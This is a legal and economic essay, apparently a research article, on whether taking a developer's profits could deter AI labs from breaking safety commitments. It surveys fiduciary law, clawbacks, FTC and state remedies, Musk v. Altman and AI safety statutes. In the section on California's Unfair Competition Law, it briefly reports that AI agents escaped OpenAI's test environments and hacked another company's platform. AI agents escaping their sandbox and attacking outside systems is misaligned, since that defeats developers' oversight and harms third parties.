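Lord Briggs's reasoning in *Rukhadze* depends on a claim about how people behave. He wrote that the defendants could not say that "human frailty in the face of temptation" had diminished. That is surely right, but it shows only that fiduciaries are still tempted, not how often the rule stops them from giving in.

Robert Stevens, a law professor at Oxford, agrees with the result in *Rukhadze* but thinks it unfortunate that Lord Briggs explained the rule as a deterrent. Stevens thinks a fiduciary has to hand over the profit because loyalty requires it. A court that takes this view doesn't need evidence that the remedy deters misconduct, but anyone who wants to use it to change how AI developers behave does.

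The United States offers a partial test. Under the corporate opportunities doctrine, directors and officers may not take for themselves a business opportunity that properly belongs to their company. In a leading 1939 case, Charles Guth, president of a company whose stores sold cola, personally bought the bankrupt Pepsi business and used his company's chemists to improve the syrup. The company's shareholders sued and won. In 2000, Delaware began letting companies waive the doctrine, and eight other states followed. A director covered by a waiver can take such an opportunity and keep the profit.

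Rauterberg and Talley (2017), in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, studied which companies adopted such waivers. They found more than 10,000 possible waivers in SEC filings, classified a large subset by hand and used it to train software to classify the rest. Well over 1,000 public companies had adopted or disclosed a waiver. The adopters tended to be fairly large and profitable, with better returns than other public companies.

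A company can have good reasons for a waiver. Prosper Marketplace, an online lender, had four outside directors who between them served on the boards of at least fourteen other companies. Three of the four worked in venture capital. Without a waiver, a director who heard of a promising deal might have had a duty to offer it to several companies at once.

When a company first disclosed a waiver, its share price rose by about 1% more than expected, though the result was generally not statistically significant. Investors did not seem alarmed that the company was giving up its claim to disloyal directors' profits. But companies chose whether to adopt waivers, and those with the most to gain presumably did so most often. A higher share price also does not show that directors took no opportunities, because shareholders might lose a few deals to them and still gain from having better-connected directors.

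Fich, Harford and Tran (2023), in *Disloyal managers and shareholders' wealth*, tried to avoid the bias that arises because companies choose whether to adopt waivers. They looked at how companies changed after their states allowed waivers, whether or not each company adopted one, and compared those changes with changes at companies in states that had not yet changed the law. Their main sample covered 9,692 American companies from 1996 to 2017. They reasoned that if managers could take discoveries elsewhere, companies would get less from research and might spend less on it.

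After the laws passed, research spending as a share of assets fell by 19% of its average level. The value of new patents fell by 18% on the same basis, and the number of patents by 9%. Inventors' chance of changing employer in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points from an average of 12.8%, and their chance of moving to a start-up rose by 0.4 percentage points from an average of 1.2%. The effects on company value were smaller where managers owned more shares or the board had more independent directors, as one would expect if disloyalty was the cause. Small companies seemed to benefit from the laws.

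If these results were right, they would be fairly strong evidence that the duty had been restraining people. But Geng, Hau and Liu (2026) dispute them in *Corporate Opportunity Waiver Laws Did Not Produce Disloyal Managers*. More than 90% of the regressions they re-examined did not replicate once they used what they consider the correct samples and specifications. They also attribute the reported fall in Tobin's q, a measure of a company's market value relative to its assets, to the collapse of the dot-com bubble. Companies subject to the waiver laws also reduced their takeover defences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their managers had become less accountable.

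In their reply, *Replication Guidance for "Disloyal Managers and Shareholder Wealth"*, Fich, Harford and Tran (2026) document some details of their work and warn that changes in standard financial databases can make replication difficult. They maintain that none of this affects their conclusions.

The timing makes the dot-com explanation plausible. Delaware, where a very large share of American public companies are incorporated, changed its law in 2000, just as technology shares were collapsing. Fich and colleagues found that innovation fell within a year of a law passing, but that waivers only became much more common from 2004. But they also found similar results outside Delaware, which counts against the crash as a complete explanation.

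The size of the effect is also surprising. The 19% fall is an average across all the companies that a law covered, so if only half of them adopted waivers and the rest kept their research spending the same, spending at the adopters would have had to fall by 38%.

There are more innocent explanations too. Geng and different co-authors had earlier suggested that waivers let competing companies share directors, who could coordinate research and avoid duplicating it. And if inventors moved to start-ups that made better use of their ideas, the economy as a whole may have gained. While the dispute over replication remains unresolved, the waiver studies cannot show that losing this remedy made managers less loyal. Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of disgorgement, because a waiver removes the duty as well as the remedy.

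### Financial advisers

There is better evidence that fiduciary duties themselves change behaviour. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) studied sales of deferred annuities, which are investments that pay out later, often in retirement. Only some American states impose a fiduciary duty on the advisers who sell them. Using records of individual sales, the researchers found that the duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point and reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

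The duty could have improved advice by raising the fixed cost of doing business, so that fewer firms entered the market, or by making bad advice more expensive to give. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found that both mattered. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, though they note in an earlier version of the paper that the number of firms would keep falling.

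The study measures the effect of the duty rather than of any one remedy for breaching it. An adviser who breaches the duty may have to pay damages as well as give up commissions, and firms may spend money on compliance just to avoid a lawsuit. The study gives some reason to think that an enforceable duty would change how AI developers behave, but it can't show whether disgorgement would do so better than damages.

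### Clawbacks of executive pay

A clawback lets a company recover executives' pay if it based the pay on accounts that later turn out to be wrong. In 2002, Congress let the SEC recover bonuses from chief executives and finance chiefs after misconduct led a company to correct its accounts. The SEC rarely used that power. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to make all listed companies adopt clawbacks, which their boards would enforce. The SEC completed the rule in 2022. These clawbacks resemble the fiduciary rule because they apply even to executives who did nothing wrong.

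Many companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before then, and researchers found that these companies corrected their accounts less often after doing so. This could mean that the accounts were more honest, that managers avoided admitting mistakes because a correction triggers the clawback, or that auditors checked less carefully.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption*, tested whether executives had found another way to inflate profits. Executives can do this in the accounts by, for example, underestimating how many customers will fail to pay. Clawbacks make that riskier, because auditors and regulators may force a correction, which can trigger the clawback. Executives can also cut research spending, which actually raises this year's profit. The accounts are then accurate and the clawback does not apply,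 even if the cut damages the company later.

The researchers matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies that had not, and compared how each group changed. Adopters manipulated their accounts less but used real business decisions to manipulate earnings more. Total manipulation did not fall, and may have risen slightly. The shift occurred mainly at fast-growing companies and those with many short-term investors, where executives were under the most pressure to meet earnings targets. Companies that made this shift reported higher profits and share returns at first, but the gains had disappeared after three years.

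Companies adopted these clawbacks voluntarily, and matching cannot remove every difference between those that adopted one and those that didn't. A board might have adopted a clawback because it already expected trouble. Manipulative cuts in research are also hard to distinguish from sensible ones, so the researchers had to treat unusually low spending as a sign of manipulation. Still, Chan and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found the same shift after Congress tightened accounting law in 2002, which makes their result less likely to be a fluke.

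Theory suggests that clawbacks could even make matters worse. *Clawbacks and Earnings Management* presents a two-period model in which a manager chooses between honest reporting, false accounting and real manipulation. A stronger clawback can lead the manager to switch from one kind of manipulation to the other, or to manipulate when they would have reported honestly under a weaker one. An older model suggests one way this could happen. If investors trust the accounts more, share prices respond more strongly to reported profits, so executives gain more from raising those profits by cutting research, which is a form of real manipulation. Companies can also offset part of a clawback by raising executives' pay or awarding bonuses that aren't tied to financial targets.

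An AI developer could shift its behaviour similarly. Suppose the hypothetical lab can save eight weeks, worth $300m, either by skipping the test it promised or by dropping a security review it never promised. If courts reliably took the profit from skipping the test, the lab could run the test, drop the review and keep the $300m. If the review mattered more for safety than the test, the release would be more dangerous than if the lab had skipped the test. A lab could also avoid triggering disgorgement by concluding that its model is not dangerous enough to need safeguards, much as an executive can avoid a clawback by not correcting the accounts.

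The fiduciary rule covers any profit sufficiently connected with the fiduciary's position, however the fiduciary made it, while a clawback covers only pay that depended on incorrect accounts. But a broad duty is also less predictable. Wilde describes the majority's test in *Rukhadze* as "shape-shifting" and complains that lawyers will struggle to advise clients on it. A developer that owed a similar duty about safety would have fewer loopholes to exploit, but it would also find it harder to know in advance which profits it could keep.

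## Which legal duties could carry the remedy

An AI developer does not normally owe fiduciary duties to the public. Anyone seeking the profits it made by breaking a safety commitment therefore has to identify another duty it breached, show that they are entitled to sue over the breach, and persuade a court that disgorgement is available for that kind of wrong.

### Contract

A promise is normally a contract only if somebody gave or promised something in return. Nobody pays a developer to publish a safety framework, and the developer doesn't ask readers to do anything in return. The developer also keeps the right to rewrite the framework.

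Courts have occasionally enforced promises made to the public. In the 1890s, the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using it as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and won her £100 in the English Court of Appeal. But Carlill had done the specific thing the advertisement asked for in return, which was to use the ball as directed.

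An American customer that chose a model because of the developer's safety framework might invoke promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding on a company that should have expected people to act on it. The court can limit the remedy as justice requires, and often awards only what the customer lost by relying on the promise, which is very little if the model works well.

A developer could instead put its safety commitment into a signed contract with a large customer, an insurer or a government. The other party could then sue and ask for disgorgement if the breach was opportunistic. But that party would have to negotiate for the commitment, and software suppliers usually insist on limiting their liability. If a thousand customers had the same term, a court would also have to decide which of them should get the hypothetical lab's $300m.

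Governments have mostly accepted promises that carry no penalties. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. The accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

Developers could also make contracts with each other, which would give a well-funded rival the right to sue, but competition law may restrict such contracts. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down AI development. An agreement to run the same safety tests might be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, but it could still delay new products.

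### The Windfall Clause

A developer can be better off breaking even a signed contract. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI developer to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, such as more than 1% of the world's economic output. There is a good argument that English law offers no adequate remedy if the developer breaks this promise.

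The usual remedy would be damages, but English courts compensate only for losses that both sides could foresee as "not unlikely" to result from a breach. If the developer broke the agreement before the windfall arrived, a judge might dismiss the prospect of one company earning 1% of world output as remote speculation. To prove that this prospect was not too remote, the claimant would need technical records that the developer controls.

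A court can sometimes order specific performance, which means making the developer do what it promised. It won't do so if the other party gave nothing in return for the promise. It may also refuse because the clause is a promise to pay money, for which damages are usually adequate. It also won't make the developer break a contract with an innocent third party, so the developer could sell its most valuable technology for a lump sum to a company that never signed the clause.

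Suppose the developer owes $10bn under the clause and sees a 20% chance that a court will make it pay. Keeping the promise costs $10bn, while breaking it costs $2bn on average, plus legal fees. Disgorgement would not change this, because the developer's gain and the claimant's loss are the same $10bn.

Drafters could improve the claimant's chances by having independent experts value the loss, or by stating in the contract that neither side considers a windfall speculative. But English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest, and a judge might treat a clause that leads to billions in damages as such a penalty. A promise of shares may be safer than a promise of cash, because courts are more willing to order the transfer of something the claimant cannot buy elsewhere.

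The same approach could help with safety commitments if a developer agreed in advance to hand over the revenue from any model it releases untested. The rule against penalties would still apply, but a claimant with a real interest in preventing untested releases would have a decent argument that the agreement complies with it.

### Negligence

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law, because American courts ask which precautions were reasonable, not just which were customary. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

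Someone injured by an untested model could cite the developer's framework as evidence that running the test was a reasonable precaution. But a negligence claim requires an injury and leads only to damages.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices without being party to a contract. Under its usual test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has often used this test against companies that broke their privacy policies. These cases are useful precedent because a privacy policy, like a safety commitment, is a promise that the company wrote, receives no payment for, and can amend. A lab could reply that its safety framework matters to hardly anyone's choice of chatbot.

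News that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies came out on 30 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post that relays other outlets' reporting. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. It has not announced any finding that either company deceived consumers.

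Even if the FTC won a case, it would have trouble taking the profit. For decades it recovered money under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. It used that section against Scott Tucker, who ran a deceptive payday lending business, and the trial court ordered him to pay $1.27bn. In that case, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorise restitution or disgorgement.

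The FTC can still seek money under section 19 of the same Act. It usually has to win an administrative case first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The court can order refunds or damages to compensate consumers for their losses, but cannot punish the company. In 1993, a federal appeals court upheld refunds under section 19 for people who had bought heat detectors after the maker exaggerated how well the devices would protect a family from fire. If a court took the same approach to the invented lab, refunds could in principle reach the full $400m that customers paid, but the FTC would have to connect those purchases to the lab's claims about testing.

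A company that breaks an existing FTC order can face very large civil penalties. Facebook agreed to pay $5bn in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. An AI developer would therefore have much more to fear from deceiving people again once it was under an order. The FTC has also made companies delete models, which takes away an asset instead of money.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and most of the leading American AI developers are based there. Private claimants can sue under the law if they have lost money or property, but they usually cannot get the defendant's profits.

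The California Supreme Court settled this in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003). Korea Supply stood to earn a commission of more than $30m if its client won a contract to sell radar equipment to South Korea. It alleged that a competitor, later part of Lockheed Martin, had won the contract with bribes and sexual favours, and it asked for the competitor's profits. The court refused because a private claimant under this law can recover only money or property in which it has an ownership interest, and the profits had never belonged to Korea Supply. A customer of the invented lab might get back some of what it paid, but it would have no claim to the $20m that the lab saved by skipping the test.

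The state's attorney general has stronger powers. A 2023 statute, AB 1366, lets the attorney general ask for disgorgement in unfair competition cases, and the money goes into a fund for victims of consumer fraud. The attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large when a company repeats a misleading claim many times. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302m against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

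A suit by the attorney general may be the most promising existing route to disgorgement for a broken safety commitment, because the attorney general does not need to prove a personal loss and a statute explicitly provides the remedy. Nobody is known to have tried this against an AI developer for breaking a safety framework. The attorney general would still have to be willing to sue and to show that the lab's conduct was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive people.

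The best-known suit against AI developers under this law seeks an injunction, not profits. Four nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by describing how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July and hacked another company's platform. It also quotes the companies' chief executives on the danger of their products.

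EconoTimes reports that the nonprofits want two injunctions. One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would stop them from using AI systems to carry out or direct research into more capable ones without human control. The nonprofits mainly argue that building such systems is unlawful in itself, whatever the companies promised. Under *Korea Supply*, the nonprofits could not claim the companies' profits in any case, because the nonprofits never owned that money.

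An injunction could cost a developer far more than $300m, because every week of delay lets competitors catch up. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the court in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it paused training of its most capable models after that filing, according to the Reuters report that Bot Mutiny relays. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the July hacking incident.

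### *Musk v. Altman*

People who run a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. If they divert those assets for private benefit, a court can make them give back what they gained. Elon Musk relied on this duty in *Musk v. Altman*, his suit against OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015. The case is the largest known attempt to take an AI developer's gains for abandoning a founding promise.

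Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others. He gave it about $38m, or 60% of its early funding, according to the filing described in Claims Journal's *Musk Seeks up to $134 Billion From OpenAI And Microsoft* (2026). He left the board in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1bn that year and $10bn more in 2023.

In 2024 Musk sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit that would develop AI safely for the public good, then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever. It argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it, and that he was now trying to hold back a competitor of xAI, his own company.

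Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring before the trial. In January 2026 she ruled that Musk had enough evidence to go before a jury. Fortune (2026) reported that only his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained when the trial began in April.

### How Musk's expert reached $134bn

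In January 2026 Musk asked for between $79bn and $134bn, based on calculations by C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist. As Darrow explains in *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, Wazzan took the nonprofit's share of the value of OpenAI's for-profit business and attributed 50% to 75% of that share to Musk's contributions. This produced $65.5bn to $109.4bn for OpenAI. A similar method produced $13.3bn to $25.1bn for Microsoft.

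The lower OpenAI figure implies that the nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth $131bn, which values the whole company at roughly $500bn.

Wazzan based his percentages on four factors: Musk's share of the early funding, the 51.2% stake Musk had proposed for himself in 2017, his stake in xAI (about 53%), and help that was harder to price, such as recruiting staff and lending his reputation (Belanger, 2026, *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI*).

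OpenAI called the method "made up". Nobody had agreed to the 51.2% stake, and xAI is a different company. Wazzan had not weighed anyone else's contribution, so OpenAI complained that he had in effect given the scientists who invented ChatGPT no credit for its value. OpenAI also pointed out that donors don't own shares in a charity. These are strong objections. Wazzan's percentages describe how much Musk helped to build OpenAI, not how much OpenAI gained by breaking a promise.

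The judge told the lawyers that she found Wazzan's report "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*, but she still let him testify. She wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that the question was whether his method was unreliable, not whether she agreed with it.

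Microsoft had objected that Wazzan did not separate gains due to Microsoft's misconduct from gains due to OpenAI's. The judge replied in the order that someone who helps commit a wrong can be liable for what the main wrongdoer did, and cited a 2014 California case in which such helpers had to give up their own profits. An investor that knowingly helped a lab break a binding safety duty might therefore have to give up its profits too.

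The judge also allowed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify that AI companies have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks. She considered this relevant to whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments, even though Russell had not studied OpenAI's safety practices. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic.

### The change of remedy and the verdict

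Shortly before the trial, Musk stopped seeking the money for himself. In a new notice, which Law360 describes in *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'*, he asked for any award to go to OpenAI's charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, make them hand over their equity and other personal benefits, and unwind the for-profit business. OpenAI (2026) objected in a court filing that Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and could not replace it "on the eve of trial".

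The change would have made the remedy a better fit for a charity. It could also have strengthened deterrence, because the executives who made the decision would have lost their own gains. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30bn.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, so they never reached his allegations. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that Musk had three years to bring a charitable trust claim. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that it had openly created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The judge was hearing evidence on remedies separately, and Wazzan had been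 testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict.

The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. No court has decided whether OpenAI held its assets in a charitable trust for the purpose Musk described, whether anyone breached that trust, or how much anyone gained from a breach.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He may struggle, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

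The time limit could cause similar trouble for claims about safety commitments. A developer that weakens its promises in small public steps leaves a potential claimant unsure when the breach happened. A claimant who waits for proof of a serious breach may find that the time limit began running years earlier.

Even a timely claim might fail because the plaintiff has no right to bring it. Under the usual rule, state attorneys general, rather than donors, enforce charitable trusts. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the verdict left open whether a donor like Musk can sue. California's attorney general declined to join his case. Neither California nor Delaware objected when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though California obtained safety conditions in the process.

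Those conditions may be more useful than the founding mission, because OpenAI accepted them in dealings with a named public official who can sue. A published safety framework involves no such official. But charity law applies only where a charity is involved, so it would not work against Google or Meta, whose AI businesses have never belonged to one.

### Investors

A developer that lies about safety may also be lying to its investors. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, investors have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misstated something important, and that they lost money as a result. Breaking a promise is not enough, because the invented lab told the truth if it intended to run its test when it said so. But it makes a false statement of fact if it announces that it has completed a test it skipped.

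A jury found that Musk defrauded Twitter's shareholders of billions of dollars in 2022 by threatening to walk away from buying the company. In November 2026 he asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the shareholders had not shown that his announcement caused the share price to fall (The News International, *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court*, 2026). An investor suing an AI developer would also have difficulty proving causation, since share prices in the industry move for many reasons.

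Investors who buy shares in a public offering have an easier claim. If the company's registration statement contains an important falsehood, they do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. But the company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused their losses. In November 2026 Anthropic set terms for an offering worth up to $64.35bn. If a false safety claim inflated the price of such an offering by 1%, investors would lose about $640m, more than twice the invented lab's gain.

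Frank warnings to investors make these claims harder to win. Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement, cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An investor who read that could hardly claim to have thought the business was safe, though the warning would not correct a false statement about a particular test.

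Private investors recover their own losses, so the SEC would have to bring a case to take the developer's gain, and it doesn't always pursue disgorgement to the end. In January 2025 it sued Musk for disclosing his stake in Twitter too late, alleging that the delay saved him $150m on the further shares he bought. Fortune (2026) reports that the agency asked for disgorgement of that sum but later dropped the request.

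### Directors

Directors owe their duties to the company, not to the public. If they ignore a serious danger in the company's main business, shareholders can sue them on its behalf. Boeing's shareholders did this after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, alleging that the board had failed to monitor safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5m to settle in 2021.

Such a claim can't take the $300m from the hypothetical lab, because the lab would be the claimant and would receive any money the directors paid. If the directors had been disloyal, the claim might recover what they gained personally, such as a bonus for releasing the model on time. Delaware's courts treat directors as disloyal if they knowingly make a company break the law, even when it is profitable. A director who approved a breach of a purely voluntary promise would face less risk of liability.

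Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so it gives no remedy to people who bear the risk but own no shares.

### Safety statutes and their penalties

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance.

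SB 53 turns a developer's own promise into a legal duty. The duty covers only the framework the developer publishes under the statute, not a fuller voluntary policy. The developer can amend that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, its duties are close to California's, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

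The EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. When it does, it must take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Act's code of practice. According to a Euronews story relayed by Bot Mutiny, the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, though legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

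The table compares the maximum penalties with the invented lab's $300m gain. It assumes a single violation, annual turnover of $20bn and a 20% chance of enforcement.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of the $300m gain | Expected cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m | 0.3% | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | 0.3% | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | 1% | $600,000 |
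| EU AI Act | $600m | 200% | $120m |

A court might find more than one violation in a single release, but it would have to find 300 violations before SB 53's penalties matched the gain. The attorney general might recover more by treating a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law and seeking disgorgement, though no court is known to have ruled on this approach.

The maximum EU fine is twice the gain. On its own, it would deter the lab if the chance of enforcement were above 50%. Combined with disgorgement, it would cost the lab $900m, and the threshold would fall to about 33%. The cap also rises with turnover, so a developer with an annual turnover of $50bn could face a fine of $1.5bn, enough to offset a $300m gain at a 20% chance of enforcement. But the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate and may well impose far less than the maximum.

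No known bill in Congress, California or New York would specifically take a developer's profit from breaking a safety commitment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would come closer to matching the penalty to the gain from releasing early. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment, and would fine them at least $1m for each day they fail to comply. At that minimum rate, releasing a model eight weeks early would cost the invented lab $56m, leaving it $244m ahead even if enforcement were certain.

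## Measuring the gain from a skipped safety step

Daily fines can total far less than a developer earned from a breach. A penalty based on the gain would avoid this, but someone would first have to measure it. In a real case, the two sides would dispute every figure behind the hypothetical lab's $300m, and the lab would also try to deduct extra costs.

### The same model, eight weeks later

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has based penalties on polluters' gains since 1978. Its outside advisers, the EPA Science Advisory Board (2005), recommended measuring how much a company's profits rose, or its losses fell, because it did not comply. This requires estimating what the company would have earned if it had complied.

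The hypothetical lab would usually have run the test and released the same model eight weeks later. Suppose the model would then have brought in $2bn before a successor replaced it, and that releasing it early brings in $2.4bn instead. The lab spent $500m training the model.

| | Release after the test | Early release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000m | $2,400m | +$400m |
| Serving costs | $600m | $720m | +$120m |
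| Test | $20m | $0 | −$20m |
| Training | $500m | $500m | $0 |
| Profit | $880m | $1,180m | +$300m |

A court that took all the profit from the model would collect $1,180m, almost four times the gain from releasing it early. English fiduciary law comes close to this, because the UK Supreme Court refused in *Rukhadze* to ask what the defendants could have earned lawfully. Without a fiduciary duty, it would be hard to justify taking the $880m that the lab would have earned anyway.

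The right comparison changes if the model would have failed its test and the lab could not have fixed it. The lab has already spent $500m on training by the time it decides whether to run the test. If it runs the test and abandons the model, it loses $520m. If it skips the test, it makes a net profit of $1,180m, so the breach is worth $1.7bn. An award of that entire profit would leave the lab breaking even, which is still $520m better than keeping its promise. A lab that suspects its expensive new model is dangerous therefore has the most to gain from not testing it.

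### Finding the extra revenue

Counting only what the lab sold during the eight weeks before the lawful release date understates its gain, because customers take time to adopt a new model. Suppose weekly sales grow by $2.5m a week until they reach $50m in week 20, then stay there. The lab sells only $90m in the first eight weeks, but it also reaches full sales eight weeks sooner. By week 28 it has taken in $400m more than if it had waited.

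The EPA Science Advisory Board describes the same effect at a company that starts operating six months before it is allowed to and needs a year to reach its full market. The early start affects its sales for 18 months, until the date when it would have reached its full market if it had started lawfully. The board thought claims of permanent gains in market share would probably be too speculative to stand up to scrutiny.

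Proving even the $400m could be difficult. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96bn, or about $10.4bn every eight weeks. The $400m would be less than 4% of that eight-week figure. Anthropic's revenue had also grown by about 47% since the previous quarter. An economist would have to separate the 4% effect from that growth and from the effects of any price changes or other product launches in the same weeks.

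Some customers of the new model would otherwise have kept paying for the lab's previous one. If the early release brings in $550m, but $150m of that comes from these customers, the extra revenue is $400m. The lab's own forecasts may be the best evidence of such amounts. An internal presentation that valued launching before a rival at $400m would be hard to explain away in court.

### Deducting costs

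*Liu* limits the SEC to net profits, but that still leaves room to argue about which costs to deduct. The $120m of serving costs should come off, because the lab would not have paid for that computing if it had waited. The lab might also ask to deduct the $500m it spent on training:

$400m − $120m + $20m − $500m = −$200m.

The award would then be zero, and the lab would keep its $300m gain even after losing the case. This calculation wrongly deducts the full cost of the model from only part of its revenue. The lab would have paid for the training whether or not it ran the test, and the sales it would have made anyway more than cover that cost.

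The lab could instead ask to deduct only eight weeks' share of the training cost. If the model stays on sale for about a year, that share is roughly $77m, and deducting it would reduce the award to $223m. This request has the same flaw, since releasing the model early did not add $77m to the cost of training it. Under the Restatement, a wrongdoer generally cannot deduct ordinary overheads that it would have paid anyway.

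Computing power is a harder case. If the lab has no spare chips, it may have to turn away other customers to serve the new model. The profit it loses on them is a cost of the early release, even though the lab pays no supplier for it. A court should deduct that lost profit unless the $400m already reflects the lost sales.

### Developers that report losses

How a court treats shared costs matters most when the developer loses money. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07bn and spent $19.18bn on research and development, according to the Chinese news site DoNews in *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026). A court that spread this research spending evenly across revenue would assign about $587m of it to $400m of sales, leaving no profit to take. The result would be the same for the third quarter of 2026, for which Dina reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn on revenue of $10bn.

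OpenAI could gain from an early release even if it loses money overall. A company that loses $10.6bn when it would otherwise have lost $10.9bn is $300m better off. If courts measured the gain by overall profit, developers that spend the most on research could break their commitments without risking any disgorgement.

A court could also mismeasure the gain by applying a company's average profit margin. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the same quarter was 15%, so $400m of revenue would imply a gain of $60m. But the adjusted figure excludes the cost of paying staff in shares. With all costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m, and the same method would show no gain.

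Anthropic's net losses are even less useful. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports a net loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) attributes $72.4bn of the $80.7bn net loss for the first half of the year to an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. If a broken promise had helped to raise Anthropic's value, it would therefore have increased the reported loss.

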